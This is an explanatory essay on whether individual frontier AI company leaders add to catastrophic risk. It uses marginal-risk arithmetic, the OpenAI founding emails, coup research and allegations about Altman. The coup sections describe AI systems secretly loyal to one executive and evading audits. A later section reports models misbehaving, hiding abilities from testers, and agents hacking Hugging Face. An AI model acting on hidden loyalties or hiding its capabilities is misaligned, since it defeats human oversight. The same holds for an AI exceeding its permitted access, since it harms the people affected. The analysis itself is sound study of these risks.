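# Is a single AI company leader's success or failure a source of catastrophic risk?

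## What the claim says and how one person's share of a risk can be measured

A small number of companies, called frontier AI companies, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers disagree about how much it matters who runs these companies. One view is that humanity could suffer or avoid a catastrophe depending on whether a single chief executive wins the contest to build the most advanced AI, loses it, or loses the job. The opposing view is that the danger is a structural risk, meaning that it comes from competition, incentives and weak institutions, and that anyone in the same job would take much the same risk.

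### Five leaders and what they decide

Five company leaders come up often in the debate. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Elon Musk runs xAI as well as the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the social media company, which has released a popular family of AI models that anyone can download.

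A chief executive has authority over several things that affect safety, including how much the company spends and on what. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* reports that Zuckerberg himself sent cold emails to AI researchers and offered hundreds of millions of dollars to recruit them. A chief executive also decides how many people and chips go to safety research when they could be used for the next product.

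Release dates matter as much. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Amodei withheld it from general sale and gave it to about 50 large firms so they could repair their own systems first. Commercial pressure usually favors earlier release. In an interview for *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University described AI teams that had to skip steps to launch before a competitor.

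Leaders also differ on military contracts. Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, while Altman and Musk have shown more enthusiasm for military work. None of the five decides such things entirely alone, because owners, boards and governments can intervene. Less famous people also have influence. According to Newmoney's *Οι αφανείς ισχυροί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, New York Magazine devoted its annual issue on power to 26 people in AI whom the public barely knows, including researchers, engineers and investors.

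### The comparison with Ford and Rockefeller

The popular form of the claim appeared in April 2026 in The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, which describes the five as holding "the fate of Western civilisation" in their hands. *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power*, a leading article in the magazine that month, credits them with "almost godlike command" over the models that will shape the future. By October, Vanity Fair's list of the powerful, which leaves out heads of state, had Altman first, Amodei second and Musk third, according to *„Vanity Fair” wskazuje nowych władców świata. Na czele Sam Altman* in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita.

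The Economist then checked the idea against history, and the results weakened it. For each of 11 waves of technology in America over 150 years, from railways to the internet, its journalists picked the five people who did most to control, distribute and popularise the technology. They scored each person on the revenue, employment and stock market value of the company at its peak, on personal wealth, and on a subjective rating of how firmly the person controlled the firm. To make the periods comparable, they scaled the figures to the economy or population of the time.

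Henry Ford ranked first. His fortune exceeded 1 percent of American GDP, his company employed about 0.15 percent of the population in 1925, and his family owned the whole company after 1919. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was richer, at about 1.5 percent of GDP, but employed far fewer people. Musk ranked eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of their car, rocket and social media businesses. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all ranked in the bottom half. Their laboratories employ few people, and none of the three controls his company as Ford did. A board can dismiss Altman, Amodei owns a small stake, and Hassabis has superiors at Google.

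The ranking is somewhat reassuring, but as The Economist concedes, it compares the peaks of finished careers with the early years of unfinished ones. Those early years are passing quickly. Rzeczpospolita reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, about seven times its level at the end of 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls AI the fastest-growing product category in history.

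The bigger problem is that the ranking measures economic power rather than the capacity to cause a catastrophe. The difference is clearest with headcount. A large workforce made Ford powerful, so the ranking gives a low score to a laboratory with few staff. But if AI does the work that employees used to do, a small staff is no longer a sign of weakness, and fewer people could refuse an order. The fear of an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power illegitimately by using AI in place of human supporters, is based on this reasoning.

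History also bears on whether such people are interchangeable. The Economist argues that tycoons were necessary to the spread of new technology, and cites Shari Eli and colleagues, who found that Ford's cheap Model T largely explains why Americans took to cars before anyone else. This is decent evidence that the Model T mattered but weaker evidence that Ford himself did, because it doesn't show how soon another manufacturer would have built a cheap car if Ford had never tried.

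### The harms in question

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or the collapse of major institutions. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including lasting tyranny. The possibility of permanent loss without extinction is important when assessing powerful individuals. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases in which humanity survives but loses about as much as it would by dying out, such as a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, or an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world. She also notes that people living just after such a takeover could not know whether it was permanent, so they could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

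The two risks are linked by a simple identity, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without that catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome after suffering the catastrophe. The last term covers existential outcomes that happen without the catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. A leader could therefore raise catastrophic risk much more than existential risk, or the reverse. For example, a company whose model helped someone start a deadly pandemic might cause a catastrophe from which the world recovers. A leader who slowly gathered power that no one could take away might do existential harm without any single disaster.

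Most of these outcomes are tail risks, meaning they are unlikely but would do very large harm. Anyone who plans only for the most likely outcome will miss them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and all five companies are trying to build it or something beyond it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that pursue their own goals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives three conditions for it. An AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has enough access to do harm. The report treats the likelihood of loss of control as an open question on which experts disagree.

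Of those conditions, deployment is the one a chief executive controls most directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that loss of control need not be accidental, since people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

### Three comparisons inside one claim

Calling a leader a source of risk means comparing the world with that leader in it to some other world. But people who make the claim have different alternatives in mind, often within the same paragraph.

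Sometimes the comparison is with the person who would take over. If Altman left OpenAI tomorrow, the board would choose a successor, probably someone acceptable to the same investors, who would inherit the same contracts and rivals. How much would change depends on Altman's replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do much the same. Musk has explained his own part in the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field) by saying he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The right comparison is with the most likely successor, because every leader looks dangerous compared with an ideal one.

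Whether a company succeeds or fails is a separate question from who leads it, since the same person can be in charge either way. If Anthropic collapsed, its researchers and customers would move to competitors, and the danger would rise or fall depending on how careful those competitors were. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose and interprets Amodei as believing he must get there before the reckless do. That belief is about which company wins, and it would support putting any equally careful person in charge of Anthropic just as much as it supports Amodei.

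The broadest version of the claim is that a few leaders should not be deciding at all, when a legislature, a regulator or a group of governments might decide instead. Several of the leaders have raised this objection themselves. Hassabis told an interviewer in February 2025 that the people leading the technology have "probably too much" responsibility (Pillay), and Zuckerberg argued that AI stays under control only if it is widely held. Altman expresses a similar worry about a few powerful players in TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei is uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power has become concentrated in the industry.

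In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that compete in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies.

There is less agreement on what should replace it. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation by July 2026. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three want independent testing and a body led by the United States, but differ over the federal government's role. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would start earlier, with whether to build such machines, and that Amodei, perhaps more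 than anyone, has made that choice for everybody else. Amodei maintains that his essays have constantly called for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, and he told CBS that some form of joint oversight by elected governments may be the right direction.

These comparisons can give opposite answers about the same person. If each of the five would be succeeded by someone who made identical choices, replacing any one of them would change nothing, but a treaty that took the decision away from all five might remove most of the danger. The treaty's benefits wouldn't show that Altman or Amodei is personally a catastrophic risk, because they would come from constraining all five rather than from replacing one person.

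### A measure for one leader

The comparison with a successor is the only one that isolates a person, and it has a natural measure:

Leader's effect = P(catastrophe with the leader in charge) − P(catastrophe with the likeliest successor in charge)

Bengio and colleagues apply the same logic to AI models when they define marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology already poses. The EA Forum, a discussion site on doing good effectively, defines a risk factor as something that raises the probability of catastrophe (specifically, existential catastrophe). A leader is a risk factor if the result is positive, and a security factor, which lowers that probability, if it is negative.

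Nobody can observe either probability directly, so it helps to break the difference into parts that evidence can reach. Either the leader's company turns out to be decisive, in the sense that its own choices settle whether the catastrophe happens, or some other company does. Write d for the chance that it is decisive. Write a for the risk in that case under the present leader, and b for the risk under the successor. Then

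Leader's effect = d × (a − b) + r

where r is the effect on rivals. A leader who rushes out a product may panic competitors into rushing too, which makes r positive. A leader whose safety rules the competitors copy makes it negative. In full, r is the change in risk when another company is decisive, multiplied by the chance, 1 − d, that one is.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of being decisive. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent under its present leader and 15 percent under the likeliest successor. Leave the effect on rivals at zero. Then

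0.3 × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.015

The leader adds 1.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

The leader's share of the total risk is small. If the risk is also 20 percent when a rival is decisive, the overall risk is 20 percent with the present leader and 18.5 percent with the successor, so replacing the leader removes 7.5 percent of it. That proportion is the same whatever the total, provided all the risks in the example change by the same factor. This is useful because published estimates of the total vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers, 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project for development at full speed. Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent, according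 to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The leader in the example accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of a 5 percent total and about 5.6 points of a 75 percent total.

In absolute terms, 1.5 percentage points is a very large risk, about one chance in 67. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, it amounts to 150,000 deaths on average. For one that kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 120 million. If only one in four catastrophes caused extinction, the extinctions alone would still account for an average of 30 million deaths. A person can therefore contribute a small share of the total risk and still be one of the most dangerous people alive. Much of the disagreement over whether leaders matter comes from people considering only one of these two facts.

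The formula holds d fixed, as though the company were equally likely to be decisive under either leader. But a brilliant fundraiser may well raise d, which adds a term equal to the change in d times the gap between the risk at this company under the successor and the risk at its rivals. If the company is safer than its rivals, a leader who helps it win lowers the total risk in this way, even if a successor would have run it more carefully. It is also unclear how large d can get. The Economist judged in April 2026 that the leading companies were only months ahead of competitors who give their models away, which suggests that few companies are decisive for long unless a lead of months is enough.

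The shares of different causes need not add up to 100 percent, because causes interact and each one's share depends on which is removed first. In the race model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, with a 25 percent risk at full speed, removing the contest between companies first closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and coordination. Averaged over both possible orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44 percent. A leader's 7.5 percent is likewise the change from removing that leader while everything else stays the same.

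The weakest input is the difference a − b. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord, a philosopher, warned readers to trust his well-known estimates only to an order of magnitude. The difference between two such estimates is very unreliable. If the invented risks change from 20 and 15 percent to 17 and 18, well within anyone's margin of error, the result becomes 0.3 × (0.17 − 0.18) = −0.003, which means the same leader makes the world slightly safer. Two forecasters can agree exactly on the total risk and still disagree about whether a given chief executive adds to it. A better estimate of the total would not settle the disagreement, because they would need to know how that person and the most likely replacement would behave when the safe choice is expensive.

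## The view that a leader's success is the danger

If one company pulled far enough ahead, its leader might control AI so capable that nobody could resist how that person chose to use it. This fear predates most of the companies involved and is one of the reasons OpenAI was founded.

### The fear behind OpenAI

In May 2015 Altman told Musk by email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Google already owned DeepMind, the laboratory that Hassabis had co-founded. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public through a lawsuit between the two men and through OpenAI's own posts. A month later Altman proposed a foundation that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. He, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet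 entrepreneurs Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would govern it, and they would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to everything in the plan, which was meant to keep AI away from one company but still left the hardest decisions to a handful of people.

Musk worried about Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind, in particular. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Two months later he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI. Because these messages come from Hassabis's competitors, they are poor evidence of what he intended.

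The founders' remedy was to spread AI widely. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reasoned that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted had already warned Musk that giving the technology away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, partly agreed and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

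By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and the role of chief executive. In an email of 13 September, Musk described a milder arrangement in which he would "unequivocally have initial control," but this would change quickly as the board grew. With 16 members he would have a quarter of the influence, and if everyone else the founders had invited onto the board opposed them, "we should probably lose."

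A week later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." He had said he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. Musk had also argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on its way to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. They shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship," so they thought it unwise to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

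They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they credited him with standing up to Musk over long-term control when they had been ready to drop the issue. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. In the published thread, Altman replied only that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

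OpenAI released these emails while Musk was suing it, with a commentary meant to rebut him, so the selection suits the company. And since Musk's terms never took effect, nobody knows whether he would have given up control as he said he would. But Sutskever and Brockman's main objection was to the structure he proposed, and it would have applied to anyone who asked for the same terms.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

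Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in detail how control of a company could become control of a country, which the emails do not explain.

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but the military rarely even attempts one in a mature democracy, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Refusal can also undo a coup. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson describes a case in Ghana where discontent with military rule became so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

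Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all these people. The report assumes systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, together with robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025 it stressed that these capabilities were far beyond any existing system. It also calculated that by 2030, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could run millions or billions of copies. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted of such systems would no longer need anyone's consent to rule.

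One of the paper's three risk factors is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Such loyalty can arise without a plot, since anyone who runs an institution has ordinary reasons to want systems that follow instructions, and managers can argue that additional ethical limits would hurt productivity. It's also hard to write better rules in advance, because leaders do have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about which orders are legal.

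Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves one person. According to the paper, the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their intentions, although in 2025 the deception was still basic and easy to detect.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. The paper predicts that the number of leading companies will shrink because costs are rising, because AI that does AI research may speed up the first company to get it, and because a government might merge the projects on security grounds. It also predicts that access will narrow inside each company, as companies restrict their most dangerous models and AI replaces many of the researchers who now need to use them. A chief executive could then have much more capable AI than anybody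 else, and outsiders might not know how capable it was. Each factor makes the others worse. For instance, someone with exclusive access would find it easier to hide a loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

A leader could use AI that works as intended to seize power. A company that learned to make AI reliably do what people want would have solved the problem behind loss of control, but it could then make its systems do what one person wants. If the company wrongly believed it had solved the problem, the coup might succeed for a while before the AI systems took power for themselves.

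The danger also doesn't require a leader who starts with bad intentions. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the head of a national AI project fears that defence officials will turn his technology into a weapon. To prevent this, he makes every new system secretly loyal to himself, and he ends up declaring himself head of state. A similar belief, that this technology is safer with us than with them, recurs in the OpenAI emails of 2015 and 2016, where its immediate result was a nonprofit.

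### A rough estimate of 10 percent

Forethought calls the risk of such a coup "alarmingly high" but believes countermeasures could make it very low. In an AXRP interview, Davidson estimated the risk for the United States at 10 percent. He called the figure "very made up" and said it was about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself.

He reached it by separating the steps he thinks fairly likely from those he doubts. It is fairly likely, in his view, that only a few companies will build superintelligence, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that they will use AI to gain at least a little more influence. He is less sure that any of them would take a really egregious step, or that the attempt would work. He suggested about 40 percent for each of these two doubtful steps, which gives

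0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

For the total to be 10 percent, the likelier steps must have a combined chance of about 62 percent. The total is very sensitive to the two guesses. If both were 20 percent, it would be 2.5 percent, and if both were 60 percent, it would be 22.5 percent. Davidson also wondered aloud whether his figure was too low, since a coup could come from a company or from the government and perhaps he should add the two. Two independent routes at 10 percent each would have a combined chance of 19 percent.

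An estimate this loose can show where people disagree, but not whether the true figure is 3 percent or 20. Someone who thinks the idea far-fetched must believe either that no leader would try it or that the attempt would fail, and evidence can bear on both claims.

### Why such a takeover might last

Past tyrannies have usually ended. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists things that have made institutions unstable, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. AI could weaken all three.

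Death has probably been the most dependable check on entrenched power. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, a debate on an effective altruism forum, includes an argument that death has always limited such power because new generations eventually change even the most settled values. An institution run by AGI would not have that limit. The argument compares it to a United States that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, ask them what the Constitution means, and treat their answer as final. A dictator could similarly leave behind an AI system with the final say on what he wanted.

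Rebellion from within would also become harder. As Forethought points out, a ruler who came to power with human allies could later replace them with AI, and strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. Other countries might be unable to help, because a country that led in AI during very fast progress could come to dominate them. Davidson thinks the United States would probably not dominate other countries in this way while power inside it remains divided, partly because many Americans value trade and alliances and partly because American companies would compete to sell AI abroad at lower prices. A dictator could stop those companies from competing.

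Sutskever, who had warned Musk about dictatorship in 2017, has also said that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships" (quoted in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). No historical case can confirm that a dictatorship could last forever. But one that outlived its founder and could not fall to an uprising might do catastrophic harm over a century or two, even if something else eventually brought it down.

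Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* estimates a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid self-reinforcing AI progress, will begin within ten years. The new means of holding on to power would then arrive in quick succession. A reader of the essay asked whether values would stay fixed if several such institutions existed and disagreed. In response to a similar objection, Amodei thinks the world could divide into autocratic blocs, none strong enough to defeat the others, and that each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. Rivalry between the blocs would therefore not free those people.

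A ruler's character matters more if he can't be removed. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of history's worst catastrophes, and that such people could pose existential risks if they had access to advanced technology. They include the chief executives of notable companies among the people whose malevolence could matter. Mild versions of these traits are common, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people at the far end of the continuum, the sort who would kill former friends to consolidate power.

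The essay describes a type of person, and applying it to Altman, Musk or anyone else would take evidence about how that individual behaves. But it does support the general point that the choice of leader could matter enormously, even when nearly all the candidates are harmless, if a small minority would use unchecked power far worse than the rest. The choice would make no difference if every chief executive would use that power equally badly.

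### AI leaders who share the worry

The leaders largely accept the argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a source of risk.

Amodei's reasons are that AI companies control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use their models, and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He writes that they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what a company would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. Persuasion is the exception that concerns him, because a company could use its products to brainwash its customers. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button," so that a handful of people could operate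 an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors describe the same mechanism.

Altman made a similar statement on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published a proposal to slow AI development. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reports that Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could gain enormous power through it. He said the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else, and he called the way between the two dangers a "narrow middle path."

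Altman made a similar argument on a podcast described in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, saying that the world is better off with several competing AI efforts that take different approaches. Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a Romanian report that relies on another outlet, describes a memo in which he set out three possible futures for his staff. He reportedly found a global regulator and a shared international laboratory acceptable. In the third future, which he called terrifying, one company builds AI strong enough to eliminate its competitors, and he guessed that it would begin by destroying everyone else's chips.

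These admissions deserve some weight, since executives seldom describe their own companies as threats to democracy. But they also serve the interests of both men, who still run companies trying to build what they warn about. Altman's preference for several competing efforts leaves room for his own, and Amodei, who ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the worse danger, has a reason to keep American companies ahead. According to Obsolete, Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. That is a fair point, and it is also a reason not to hand his company over to a government.

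### How big a lead it would take

The argument is strongest when one company is far ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which whoever controls superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and would be beyond political checks. Forethought holds that the risk would be serious even with several companies of similar ability, but significantly higher with only one. Davidson told AXRP that even two separate companies would provide much of the protection. Each could inspect the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army that used both companies' systems would not depend on either.

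By that standard the situation in 2026 is fairly encouraging. At least five companies are competing, and in April The Economist judged that the leaders were only months ahead of models that anyone can download. Past predictions that one company would dominate have also proved wrong. In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that without drastic action every company except Google would become irrelevant. That December he put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant at 0 percent without a dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI did find the money, and four years later it released ChatGPT. The number of serious competitors has grown so far, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI gives leading companies compounding advantages that steadily eliminate competition, which would concentrate power without a coup.

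But a lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI takes over AI research, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains. Under ordinary exponential growth, a company that stays three months ahead keeps the same proportional advantage, which is about 19 percent if capability doubles every year. When growth is faster than exponential, the proportional advantage from a three-month lead keeps increasing, even if both companies follow the same growth path.

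A simple curve shows the effect. Let the leader's capability at time t be 1 / (T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches some date T. A rival follows the same curve s months later. Then

Leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 1 + s / (T − t)

If s is three months, the leader is 12.5 percent ahead two years before T, twice as capable as the rival three months before T, and four times as capable one month before T. Real growth can't continue without limit, because chips, electricity and experiments take time, and once growth slows the rival catches up. The rival is also only three months behind throughout, so the leader would have to use those months to do something lasting, such as buying up the supply of chips or getting the government to restrict competitors. Altman's remark about destroying other people's chips is relevant because a leader who can prevent anyone from catching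 up can make a temporary advantage permanent.

The speed-up is now a near-term possibility. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability. Wang was implicitly reacting to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. Forethought wrote in April 2025 about capabilities far beyond those of the time, and AI systems have since advanced a good part of the way toward them.

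Comparisons between companies may also understate the gaps, because they mostly cover released models, and companies use new models internally for months before release. Even so, evidence from late 2026 suggests that no single company could now overpower the rest. That conclusion would be much less certain after six months of research done mainly by AI. A safety case that depends on close competition would have to be checked repeatedly during the period when outsiders know least.

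### Company leaders and heads of state

People other than a chief executive could carry out such a plan, and some are probably better placed to do it. Forethought names heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects. Davidson argues that an AI company has the most advanced systems by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive use of them. But he adds that a president can do much of the work in the open by claiming legal authority over the army and the civil service, while an executive would have to do it in secret.

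A hidden loyalty would be hard to keep secret, because employees might find it or someone might discover it years later with a better test. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of one company's model, and they already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson told AXRP that it might be impossible to predict whether a company's attempt would work, which gives a plotter a reason to hesitate.

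Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested another reason. An executive who managed to give an AI system a hidden loyalty would know that hidden loyalties are possible, and should wonder whether the system was secretly disloyal to its maker. The heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives, so even a one in 20 chance of causing an AI takeover would be a bad bet for them. Davidson was not convinced, because a company could have much better tests than outsiders do, and one already willing to release the system would have accepted most of that risk. He conceded that a plotter would want to spread the system through the army faster than competitors could spread theirs, and that someone who truly feared losing control of AI would be reluctant to do so.

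*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises a more general objection, that concentrated power alone is not enough to establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. According to the coup argument, they fail because they have always relied on people who could refuse, and AI may make those people unnecessary. This explanation is convincing only once AI has replaced them in the positions that matter, above all in the armed forces. Until then, a chief executive with a superb model would still face soldiers, judges and police he does not control.

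How much of the danger comes from one particular leader depends partly on who would replace them. If, for illustration, half of Davidson's 10 percent came through companies and was divided equally among the five leaders, each would account for one percentage point. If a company's most likely successor were just as prone to seize power, replacing the leader would not reduce the danger, which would lie in the position, as Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017. If the successor were half as prone, the leader's own effect would be half a percentage point, or a 1 in 200 chance of a dictatorship in the United States.

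## The view that a leader's judgement is the danger

A leader who doesn't want to rule anyone could still cause a catastrophe by running a company badly. They might give safety researchers too few resources, release a model before anyone understands it, or mislead the people whose job is to object. Any of these could lead to humans losing control of AI, or to someone using it to kill on a huge scale, but only if several other things also went wrong. There is much better evidence that leaders do these things than that a catastrophe would result.

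### From a decision to a disaster

Suppose a company gives its safety researchers too few chips, and they fail to find a reliable way to control very capable models. The company builds such a model anyway. The model has goals of its own and enough access to other computers to pursue them, and people cannot regain control. Former OpenAI staff have described safety research stalling for lack of computing power. As evidence that a model could have its own goals, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites experiments in which models misbehaved badly despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A small failure of control has also happened outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies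 wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Nobody has yet seen a case in which people could not regain control.

An early release can do harm even if the model has no goals of its own. Tests could miss a dangerous ability, and one of the millions of people with access to the model could use it to make a weapon. Häggström's example of a release under uncertainty is GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's technical report said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research, but OpenAI released it anyway. Häggström admits that no model has caused a society-wide disaster, which he puts down mostly to the models' limited abilities.

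He also argues that the companies' tests can't ensure safety. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a clever model may hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers are exposed to the model. If he is right, even a very careful chief executive could not know that a powerful model was safe. That strengthens the case against building such models, but a leader's care would then make less difference, so the case against any particular leader is weaker.

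A leader who misleads a board or a colleague harms nobody directly, but keeps them from catching other mistakes they might otherwise have caught. According to sworn testimony, this happened at OpenAI. No catastrophe has happened, so there is no known case in which a better-informed board would have prevented one.

### The New Yorker's case against Altman

The fullest public case against one leader's judgement is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's long article about Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Farrow said they had investigated for a year and a half, interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

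Much of the article rests on two sets of private papers. In 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company. One of his memos begins with a list of things Altman allegedly did consistently, and according to Tech Brew the first item is "Lying." The other set is more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI. He concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

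Farrow and Marantz concede that neither collection contains a single decisive piece of evidence. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* reproduces their examples, several of which are petty. For instance, Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and gave conflicting accounts of who should appear on a live stream.

Two of the allegations relate more clearly to catastrophic risk. OpenAI's charter promised that it would stop competing with another company, and help it, if that company came closer to building AGI safely. Amodei made this promise his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and Altman agreed to it. Amodei then found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Amodei says that Altman denied the provision existed, and that he had to read it aloud from the text. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The promise was one of the few written mechanisms for ending a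 race, so a veto over it mattered.

The other allegation is that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman failed to mention it in many hours of board briefings. A director learned of it from an employee as she left a meeting.

### The missing computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that the real share was between 1 and 2 percent. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

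Two years earlier, Kahn (2024) had reported much the same in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing six anonymous sources. They said the team never came close to 20 percent and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

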